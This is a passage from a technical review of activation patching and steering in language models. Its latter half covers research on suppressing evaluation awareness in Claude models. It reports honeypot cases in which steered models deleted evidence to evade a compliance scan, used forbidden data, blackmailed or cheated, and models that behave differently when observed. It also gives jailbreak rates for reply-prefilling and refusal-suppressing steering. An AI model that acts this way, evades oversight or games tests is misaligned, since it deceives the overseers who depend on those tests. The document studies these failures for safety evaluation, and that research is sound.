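The flagged edits for agreement and gender were all at the last token in layer 20. Mean-difference and whole-state patching at that site produced no flagged successes, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. Like the planted hijack and distributed pathways, the flagged edits pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range rather than activating normally silent ones.

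Liu and Chen call these *candidate* wrong-mechanism successes because there is no pathway to switch off as a check. Later layers may also compensate for the correction, which can make HPC overstate how much the answer depended on the unnatural activity. The flagged edits also had larger leads than whole-state patches at the same site, so some could have lost a full natural lead without changing the answer, like the last edit in the three-neuron example.

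They were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural states than the whole-state patches were. In the benchmark, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. The two comparisons are different, but this is another reason not to use closeness to natural states as a warning sign.

### How much the low rates prove

A low rate of flagged edits is informative only if the test flags hidden pathways when they exist. Liu and Chen checked this by applying the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. HPC flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

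The low rates are therefore good evidence that visible pathways produced few of the successful edits. If naturally occurring ones were as easy to detect as the planted ones, a flagged rate of 0.8% would mean that they produced only about 1% of successes. But the low rates are almost no evidence about in-range pathways, because HPC might have flagged no more than 2.6% of successful edits even if every one had depended on an unnatural combination of ordinary neuron values.

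The check also doesn't cover pathways that run through attention or other tokens, because HPC corrects MLP neurons at the last token only. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen examined only every second one of the later MLP layers.

Attention may be the most important omission. At sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention carried most of the effect of DAS. Their models were unmodified, and their edits were not exaggerated, since patching along one direction never changes a state more than patching the whole state does. The effect also depended more on attention in some other grammar tasks than in agreement, one of the few tasks Liu and Chen studied.

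The two sets of results don't conflict. To switch a model's answer, an edit typically needs an effect about half as large as T, the effect of replacing the whole prompt. About nine in ten of the DAS effects at those sites were smaller than that. Liu and Chen examined only edits that switched the answer, so their check would have left out most of these smaller effects.

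## Whether any prompt could produce a steered state

A patched state comes at least partly from a run on a real prompt. Steering adds a vector that no single prompt produced, so researchers usually have no source run to compare the result with. When they steer a model into dangerous behaviour, or away from treating a prompt as a test, what they learn about the original model depends on whether some prompt could produce the same state or one close to it.

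### Making a steering direction

The simplest way to make a steering vector, described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), uses one pair of contrasting prompts. The researcher runs the model on both, records its state at one layer for each, and subtracts one state from the other. The more common method, used earlier for refusal, subtracts the average state over one large set of prompts from the average over another, so that peculiarities of individual prompts mostly cancel out. The researcher then adds the resulting vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the state at each token.

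Suppose two harmful prompts give the states (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference v is (4, 1). Adding v to the harmless states gives (5, 3) and (5, 1). These have the same average as the harmful states, but neither came from a harmful prompt.

If the researcher instead uses only one prompt on each side, with states (4, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (3, −1). Adding v to (1, 2) gives exactly (4, 1), so steering is the same as whole-state patching in this special case.

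### The theorem

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1 over the model's random weights before training, no prompt reproduces a steered state.

They build on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A model is *injective* if different prompts always give different states at the last token. The proof goes as follows:

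1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights.
2. This function is *real-analytic*, an especially strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on so thin a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it.
3. Find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. This rules out "zero everywhere".
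4. Show that gradient descent can't squeeze a whole region of possible weights into the thin set, so the result survives training.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared states in six language models, billions of times in all, and found no two prompts with the same state.

Mishra and colleagues apply the argument to the squared distance between one prompt's natural state and another's steered state. The steering vector is a difference between averages of states, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. They again need only one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero. They construct this setting by hand, mostly by switching off nearly all of the network so that a state depends only on the token or its position.

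The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also requires at least two prompts on each side of the contrast, which excludes the single-pair case above. The prompts must vary in length, and the prompts on one side must not all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues write that this assumption holds for all practical contrast sets. Taken literally, it fails for most chat models, because their prompts all begin with the same special tokens. The proof seems to need only a much weaker assumption, so the problem is probably in the wording and not in the result.

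They also consider a vector chosen to force a match. If v equals the difference between two prompts' unsteered states at one token, adding it to the first prompt's state produces the second's at that token. At the next token the steered state almost surely differs from the second prompt's, because v would have to equal a different difference. A researcher could maintain the match by choosing a new vector for every token, but this would again be patching.

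The proof uses injectivity, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A model with a limited context accepts finitely many prompts, so it has finitely many natural states at a given layer. Only finitely many steering vectors can turn a given state into one of these, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous range will not be one of them. The longer proof is needed because researchers compute the steering vector from the model itself rather than drawing it at random.

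### What an exact mismatch leaves open

Suppose prompts could produce only the values 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Shifting one of these values by a random amount would almost surely give a value that no prompt could produce, but any result between 0 and 1 would be within 0.0005 of one that a prompt could. The theorem holds at any fixed nonzero steering strength, even one too small to noticeably change the output. It therefore doesn't establish whether a steered state is far from the states that prompts produce, or whether the model behaves differently in it.

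The same point applies to ordinary prompts. If the mapping from prompts to states is injective, meaning that no two prompts share a state, then adding a comma to a prompt produces a state that no other prompt can reproduce. This doesn't imply that no other prompt could produce the same answer.

The exact guarantee also doesn't carry over to real computers, which round their numbers. A state in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are about 10^9,864 possible states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a last-token state. The proof therefore no longer shows that the probability of a prompt producing a particular steered state is zero, though the shared states don't show that any prompt does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds numbers coarsely,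 and leave for future work how close steered states come to natural ones.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: the 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

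The first search used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its states. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural states, where the distance between the right token's state and the target was about zero. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the nearest token's state was far from the steered one.

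When the researchers accepted the nearest token anyway, SipIt usually rebuilt the original prompt, which then produced the ordinary, unsteered answer. They take this as a sign that steering causes shifts no other prompt can reproduce. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length and, at each step, changes only the latest token. The original token's natural state is |λ| times the length of v away from the steered state. Another token can be nearer only if swapping the two tokens moves the state in the direction of v. An instruction at the start of the prompt, such as a description of an evil character, would more plausibly produce such a shift, but SipIt can't add one.

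The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. They compared the natural states at the request and its answer with the steered states at the same tokens. In Llama, the distance between the two was smallest with no examples and grew as the researchers added more, although 32 to 64 examples often got the model to comply. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly.

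Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms. The distance doesn't establish this, because it counts every difference between the states. Suppose steering moves a state 3 units along v. A long prompt might move it the same 3 units along v and also 4 units perpendicular to v, because the text before the request has changed. The prompt would then have reproduced the entire steering shift, but the distance to the steered state would have grown from 3 to 4. Measuring the movement along v separately would show whether the prompt had reproduced the shift.

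### The same behaviour from another state

When the researchers told Llama to copy a steered answer word for word, it did so, though its states still differed from the steered ones. A real prompt can therefore produce steered behavior, contrary to the paper's description of its result at one point as showing that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

They also forced the reply to begin with "Here", which makes a refusal unlikely. The table gives the percentage of 572 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

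| Model | No attack | Reply starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

The score counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so it probably overstates how much the models really helped. Still, in the first three models, text alone overcame refusal nearly as often as steering did, or at least much more often than before.

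The last model had extra training to stay safe when its internal states are perturbed. Steering succeeded on this model but the "Here" attack never did, which supports the paper's advice to report the two kinds of vulnerability separately. However, the failure of this one attack doesn't show that every prompt would fail.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) directly compares steered states with those that the same models reach when a prompt asks for the trait. Methods that edited every layer learned vectors with little in common, even at layers where the steered states were close to the prompted ones. Closeness to a natural state therefore doesn't show which direction the model uses. Behaviour doesn't show this either, because different vectors at one layer can cause the same change in behaviour to first order, as *Activation Flow* (2026) notes.

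### Steering along a curve

If steered states need to be close to natural ones, the path that steering takes matters as well as its endpoint. Suppose natural states lie along a semicircle with a radius of 1. The straight line between its two ends passes through the centre, which is a distance of 1 from every natural state. A path along the semicircle stays close to natural states.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it learned to predict numbers with roughly the right mean and spread. They took states from lists with a mean of 300 and steered them halfway towards states from lists with a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the spread had grown well beyond the intended 100. Steering along a curve through the natural states kept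 the spread much closer to 100.

The unedited model also made widely spread predictions for a while when the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through. Straight steering clearly missed the intended kind of state, but it may have ended up near another kind that real prompts produce.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested curved paths more broadly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" To fit a path, they reduced the states at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged the states for questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve for weekdays is a loop with the days in order.

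They fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities. To measure how natural a steered output was, they calculated its distance from the nearest point on this curve:

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

Here p is the steered output and q is the natural one. If the two are identical, the distance is 0. If p gives Tuesday and Friday a probability of 0.5 each and q gives Tuesday a probability of 1, the distance is −log √0.5 ≈ 0.35. The *energy* of a path adds up these distances from start to finish, so a lower energy means more natural outputs.

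| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths had 2.8 times less energy than the straight ones. They moved the probability through neighbouring answers, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight paths, it jumped between distant answers, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

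These results are good evidence that the curve matters to the model's later layers, but they define "natural" only by an output curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to questions with one right answer. Given a sentence about a meeting on "either Monday or Thursday", the unedited model might split its probability between two distant days, which the measure would count as unnatural.

They also ran the test in reverse, searching for internal states that would produce the outputs along a path on the output curve. The states they found followed the curve of natural states better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. However, they searched only the 32 main directions in which the task's natural states vary, which favours natural solutions and would exclude many hidden pathways.

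This improvement doesn't change the theorem's conclusion. A curve has infinitely many points and the model has finitely many prompts, so almost every point on the curved path is also a state that no prompt exactly produces.

The method also needs a concept whose values have a known arrangement, and the researchers haven't tested it on refusal or sycophancy. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried another curved method on less orderly traits, with mixed results. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it raised a rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering. These figures measure how strong the effect was, not how natural the states were.

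### What happens as strength grows

Strong steering tends to make a model incoherent. Mishra and colleagues, for example, halved the recommended strength of the persona vector in two models because the full strength produced garbage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this loss separately from the intended effect. For each question, they used two answers that differed only in the property, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review:

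- Preference: log(P₊ / P₋)
- Utility: log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers, P₊ and P₋, from 0.2 each to 0.36 and 0.04. Preference rises from 0 to 2.2, while utility stays at −0.4. If stronger steering reduces the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference is still 2.2, but utility falls to −4.6 because nearly all the probability has gone to other text.

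In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference first changed in proportion to the strength m and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues explain both trends by *validity decay*, the idea that later layers process a state less reliably the further it lies from the region of natural states. For positive m, they model the remaining validity as

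D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which validity peaks, and L and p control how fast it declines. Apart from constants, utility is proportional to D(m), and preference contains the term m × D(m). With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = ½, the two behave as follows:

| Strength m | D(m) | m × D(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
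| 10 | 0.20 | 1.96 |

Going from 4 to 10 hardly strengthens the preference but costs more than half of the remaining validity.

The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings. That confirms the shape of the trend but is little evidence about its cause. Each side of D has three adjustable numbers and the preference curve has three more, so the curves could fit many smooth trends. Xu and colleagues also assume that a region of natural states exists and don't measure the distance to it. Under the theorem, a steered state has no exact match at any strength, but their measurements show that coherence barely changes while the strength is low.

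### Turning an edited state back into text

A researcher can also train a model to write a prompt instead of searching for one. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intervention Lens*, two years before *MANCE*. They encoded short biographies with GTR-base, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector. They then edited the gender in each vector and passed the edited vector to an *inverter*, a language model trained to reconstruct text from such vectors. The inverter writes a draft, encodes it, compares the draft's vector with the edited one and revises the draft.

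The MiMiC edit gives the vectors for biographies of one gender the same average and spread as those for the other. Human annotators then read 82% of the originally female biographies as male, up from 3%, and 86% of the originally male ones as female, up from 10%. The edit also changed more than gender. "Dr." often became "Ms" in biographies of male doctors, and "developer" became more common in biographies changed from female to male.

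Some changes come from the inverter itself, which often alters numbers and places even without an edit. A profession classifier reached 86.4% accuracy when trained on the original biographies but 81.5% when trained on unedited reconstructions. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared word frequencies in edited and unedited reconstructions, though they acknowledge that this can't fully separate the effects of the edit from those of the inverter.

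Erasure shows a more basic problem, because the inverter can fill in the property that the edit was meant to remove. After LEACE removed gender from the vectors of female biographies, annotators read 66% of the resulting texts as male, up from 11%, and only 8% as unclear. The inverter has to write some text, and biographies in English almost always indicate gender, so it added one. The text therefore misrepresents the edited vector.

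A readable counterfactual can help find side effects of an edit, but an inverter can turn a vector into fluent text even if no text would produce that vector. Encoding the new text and measuring how far the resulting vector is from the edited one would show whether a natural state lies nearby. Avitan and colleagues mainly judged the texts by fluency, human ratings and word frequencies, which don't measure this distance.

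To support a claim about behaviour, the prompt must also make the unedited model behave as the edited one did. The prompts that SipIt reconstructed from steered states were readable, but they did not produce the steered behaviour in the unedited model.

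## Steering a model out of the belief that it is being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Recent language models often write that a scenario looks like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. To investigate this, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have used steering to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the model then misbehaves.

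Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It is *verbalised* if the model mentions it in its output, and *unverbalised* if it shows only in the internal states. Researchers suppress it to support the most ambitious kind of conclusion from an edit, about how the original model would behave in a real situation. Almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered state exactly, so the argument requires real situations to produce states that resemble it in the ways that matter for behaviour.

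### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The main test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report for that model, used 100 *honeypots*, artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model is a company's assistant and has shared proprietary material with students. A compliance scan may soon expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any scenario, but it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them.

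The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time:

- Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text".
- Six were other features that the researchers picked by ad hoc methods, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. One had the label "living in a simulation or dream".
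- Four were differences between the model's states on two contrasting prompts. One pair described a scenario as fictional or real, and another described an AI as undergoing testing or having a conversation.

They applied the edit at every token. Weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced garbled text, so they adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest observable effect without much degradation. They then used a classifier to remove the remaining garbled transcripts.

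Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, and steering away from some of them also led to misaligned actions. The table gives the rates in percent, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Test | Mentions a test, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80 | 0 | 0 to 8–9 | about 11 |
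| Research sabotage | 100 | 0 | up to a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

On the honeypots, steering with most directions produced misaligned actions at a rate between 1% and 5%, or none. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random features, using vectors of the same length as the other feature vectors. This reduced mentions of a test less than steering with the other vectors did, and it caused no misaligned actions.

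They also ran 50 automated audits, which are longer conversations in which another model invents a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Steering along several directions raised the scores for concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well above those of random features. In one audit, the unedited model refused to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Most of the increase came from complying with harmful instructions, and the steered model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

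Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness but also reflects real improvement, since even under the most effective steering it was misaligned less often than Sonnet 4. If anything, the comparison understates the improvement, because the researchers did not suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.

A second argument that the model genuinely improved is weaker. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the steering and sometimes took misaligned actions on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic inferred that later training had also improved the model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. But steering with nearly every direction eliminated mentions of a test in the earlier snapshot, while in the final model it often only reduced them. The final model may have behaved better under steering because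 it kept more of its evaluation awareness.

### Repetitions in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with more tests. Suppressing some of the directions slightly increased blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt the model into it, while suppressing random features did not. Two other tests, one of research sabotage and one of framing someone for a crime, showed no change.

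Results on tests of deception and sycophancy were less clear. Steering along several directions worsened the scores, but other directions improved them, and random directions sometimes changed them by as much. Anthropic therefore judged that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. Without the random directions, Anthropic could easily have reported the worse scores as evidence of a hidden tendency to deceive.

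In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes a similar overall finding for that model, a modest increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. The blogger agrees with Anthropic that evaluation awareness is not distorting the results much yet.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more refined form of this steering on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of closely matched prompts. Each pair differed in whether an agent recognises that it is being tested, whether someone monitors its outputs, or whether it behaves differently when observed. The control directions came from pairs with a similar structure but neutral content, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it. The researchers steered at all layers, using roughly the highest strength that kept unusual outputs negligible.

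All three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of a test. The largest effect was on cooperation with human misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, however, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

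### Rival explanations of the increase

An increase in misaligned behaviour under steering has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things about other experiments.

| Explanation | What else should happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit removed the recognition, and the model's underlying tendency showed | The unedited model behaves worse when it does not recognise the test | Compare unedited runs with more and less evaluation awareness |
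| The edit damaged the model | Unrelated edits of the same strength also cause misbehaviour, and abilities decline | Steer along random directions and test abilities |
| The direction carried other content | The edit changes behaviour even where the model did not suspect a test | Apply it to ordinary conversations, and steer along directions with the same other content |

General damage is the easiest to rule out, at least for the largest effects. The ten random features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, but if one feature in ten could cause them, ten random draws would still miss all such features 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The random features had the same length as the other features but not as the prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied. The neutral prompt pairs for Mythos Preview are a better control, because they went through the same procedure as the directions of interest.

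Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 had no significant effect on a test of practical biology knowledge, although a model could retain that knowledge and still become worse at weighing the consequences of an action. Sonnet 4.5's responses give mixed evidence about whether steering impairs abilities. The model that used the forbidden data evidently understood the rule it was breaking. In the honeypot about the student files, however, the steered model deleted the evidence without any of the reasoning that normally accompanies misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat.

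Controls that use random directions do much less to rule out effects from other content in the steering vector. Suppose that a direction t represents being tested, a perpendicular direction e represents ethical caution, and a researcher unknowingly steers away from the mixture v = (t + e)/√2. Subtracting 4v removes 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 units of each. The model might then misbehave because it is less cautious, even if evaluation awareness had no influence on its behaviour. A random direction would probably contain little of either, so subtracting it would not have this effect, and the effect of subtracting v would look specific to evaluation awareness. The random control in the BERT experiments had the same weakness.

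Anthropic considered such a mixture unlikely because neither the feature labels nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad behaviour. But a direction can affect behaviour without representing ethics. A model with a weaker representation of "fake or suspicious content" may be more gullible, which would make it easier to lead into harm in real use too, where some content is fake. The prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed are also hard to interpret, because they differ in the agent's honesty as well as in its evaluation awareness.

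The edit may also change whether the model treats the scene as fiction or reality. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, steering the model towards "real" made its behaviour worse, whereas it should have improved if the model just took more liberties in fiction. This fits the idea that the model had been behaving well because the scene looked staged. But the edit might also have made the instructions seem more authoritative, and a model that obeys them more readily would produce the same scores.

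The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the edit changes behaviour at least sometimes through content other than evaluation awareness. On the deception and sycophancy tests, the unedited model rarely mentioned being tested, yet steering changed its scores in both directions. Either the model had recognised the tests without mentioning it, or the edit was changing something else. Steering the model in ordinary conversations would help to tell which, because an edit that removes only evaluation awareness should change little when the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

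### Removing too much or too little

Steering too strongly could give a misleading result even if the direction represented only being tested. Suppose values along the direction lie between 0 and 1 in real use but reach 4 at a few revealing tokens in a honeypot. Subtracting 4 from every token's value brings those few back to about 0, but it also moves tokens already at 0 to −4, which never occurs in real use. This is a realistic concern when researchers subtract the same vector everywhere, because sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most tokens. A more careful edit would set each token's value to one measured in real use.

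The steering can also remove too little of the model's evaluation awareness. Researchers judge it partly by whether the model stops mentioning a test, but an edit may stop the model from mentioning the test without stopping it from recognising one. If so, finding no misaligned actions, as on the financial crimes test, would not show that the model behaves well when it is unaware of being tested. Anthropic raises the related possibility that some features mainly affect whether the model talks about a test, while others mainly affect whether it recognises one.

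### Evidence from unedited runs

Studying the unedited model avoids both problems, because it compares states the model produces by itself. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Almost no responses both mentioned a test and were misaligned. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. The features were even weaker predictors, though still better than chance, when the researchers measured them only on the prompt.

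This supports the first explanation, but only for a small part of the variation in behaviour. The prompts also differ in ways other than how artificial they look, and an obviously staged scenario may be less tempting. Some scenarios produced unusually high rates of unverbalised awareness in Mythos Preview, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in them.

The newer system cards rely more on *natural language autoencoders* to detect unverbalised awareness. Each consists of two language models, one that describes an internal state in words and one that reconstructs the state from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although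 the descriptions become more informative as it proceeds.

The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses this method and includes no steering. It describes cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test, didn't mention it and behaved well. In other cases, of "knowingly failing an evaluation", the descriptions indicated that the model considered the environment fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. The researchers mostly used transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, from an early snapshot of the model, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is.

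The second pattern undermines the steering experiments' assumption that evaluation awareness makes a model behave better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding by Google DeepMind researchers about Gemini. The effect of recognising that a scenario was artificial depended on the purpose Gemini attributed to it. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, so suppressing the recognition should improve behaviour in those cases. If suppression improves behaviour in some scenarios and worsens it in others, the average effect could be close to zero even though evaluation awareness matters in both.

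A prompt can also change how a model interprets a situation, without creating an unnatural state. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice presents the result as tentative. The line may work as a hint to behave well, and it adds evaluation awareness, whereas steering tries to remove it. The 27-point drop is still much larger than any effect of steering on Sonnet 4.5's honeypot results, which suggests that "modest" may no longer describe the effect in the newest models.

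In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects". In November, its white-box analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 found evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% comes from a judge model's scoring of what an investigator found in the internal states, so it can't replace an experiment that changes the awareness and measures the result.

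### A model trained to behave differently under test

Nobody knows beforehand how Claude would behave if it didn't recognise the test, so the steered behaviour can't be compared with a right answer. Hua and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model to behave differently when it is being tested. The training determines how the model behaves outside tests, and successful steering should restore that behaviour during a test.

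The rival explanations are easier to tell apart in a model trained to behave differently under test than in Claude. Suppose a developer trains a model to end its answers with a particular word in real use but never under test. If steering makes the word appear during a test, general damage is a poor explanation, because a damaged model would be unlikely to produce that word by accident. Misaligned behaviour does less to rule out damage, because a model can go wrong in many ways.

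If the direction is computed from the trained model, it may capture more than the model's representation of being tested. The model's states under test and in real use may also differ in whether it is preparing to produce the word. Steering along that difference could directly cause the model to produce the word without changing its representation of being tested. Researchers can reduce this risk by computing the direction before they train the behaviour.

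Prompting is the natural comparison. If telling the model that it is deployed brings the word back as reliably as steering does, testers don't need the edit. If the model still acts as though it is being tested after the prompt, but steering succeeds, the edit does something this prompt does not.

Success on a trained model would show that steering can reveal behaviour that a test conceals, but it would be weaker evidence that steering has done so in Claude. Training can tie one behaviour to one consistent cue, while Anthropic suspects that both evaluation awareness and the tendencies it affects are complex and multidimensional in Claude. The 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5 did have different effects. Awareness that arose without such training may also improve behaviour in one scenario and worsen it in another, whereas the trained difference is known to go one way.

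It is also hard to choose how strongly to steer. If a model was trained to have a known behaviour, researchers can increase the strength until that behaviour returns, but they have no such target for Claude. For Sonnet 4.5, they chose the strength that gave the largest observable effect short of significant degradation. Choosing the strength this way resembles the training objectives that made DAS exaggerate its effects, and it could turn a slight tendency into a noticeable one. A strength calibrated on a model with a known behaviour may not suit another model, or even another direction in the same model.

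A method's failure on a trained model would be more likely to carry over to Claude than its success. If the method can't recover a simple difference that researchers trained into a model, its failure to find one in Claude offers little reassurance. Steering might also create misbehaviour that the original model wouldn't show. Testing for this error requires a model trained to recognise tests but to behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Steering should leave that model's behaviour unchanged, so any misbehaviour that appeared would have to come from the edit.

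## General standards for trusting an explanation drawn from an edit

When researchers train a model to have a known behaviour, they have a right answer to compare their edits with, but only for that model. Several proposed standards don't need a right answer, so researchers can apply them to any network.

### Matching edits to an algorithm

In *causal abstraction*, the theory behind DAS, an explanation is a small algorithm. Geiger and colleagues define the algorithm as faithful to the degree that edits to it and matching edits to the network give the same results.

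In the three-number addition task, suppose the inputs are digits a, b and c. The network's hidden state is (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (a + b, c, a), and its output is h₁ + h₂. Nothing later in the network reads h₃. Two algorithms would explain its answers:

- Left-first: compute S = a + b, then S + c.
- Right-first: compute T = b + c, then a + T.

The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so only an edit can tell them apart. With 1, 3, 5 as the input and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing S gives 14, as before, but replacing T gives 1 + 11 = 12. In the network, swapping h₁ gives 14 and no swap of hidden numbers gives 12, so the left-first algorithm passes and the right-first one fails.

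An algorithm can also pass only some of the tests. If h₁ could not exceed 15, the left-first algorithm would be wrong whenever the source's first two digits added up to more than 15. That happens for 6 of the 100 possible pairs, so IIA would be 94%. This average doesn't show that every failure involves a large sum. Beckers and colleagues proposed a measure based on the largest discrepancy, which would give an error of 3 here.

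Geiger and colleagues could test all 81 inputs to a small hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes, as well as all 6,561 combinations of an input with one source input and all 531,441 combinations with two. Researchers can test only a sample of the possible inputs and combinations in a language model.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

The right-first algorithm failed because the test swapped the hidden numbers without transforming them first. DAS rotates the state before swapping, and the theory allows any reversible map. One such map turns the state into (h₃, h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂), which equals (a, b + c, c), and the second coordinate, b + c, is T.

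| | Hidden state | Translated state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 3, 5 | (4, 5, 1) | (1, 8, 5) | 9 |
| Source 4, 5, 6 | (9, 6, 4) | (4, 11, 6) | 15 |
| Input with T swapped | (7, 5, 1) | (1, 11, 5) | 12 |

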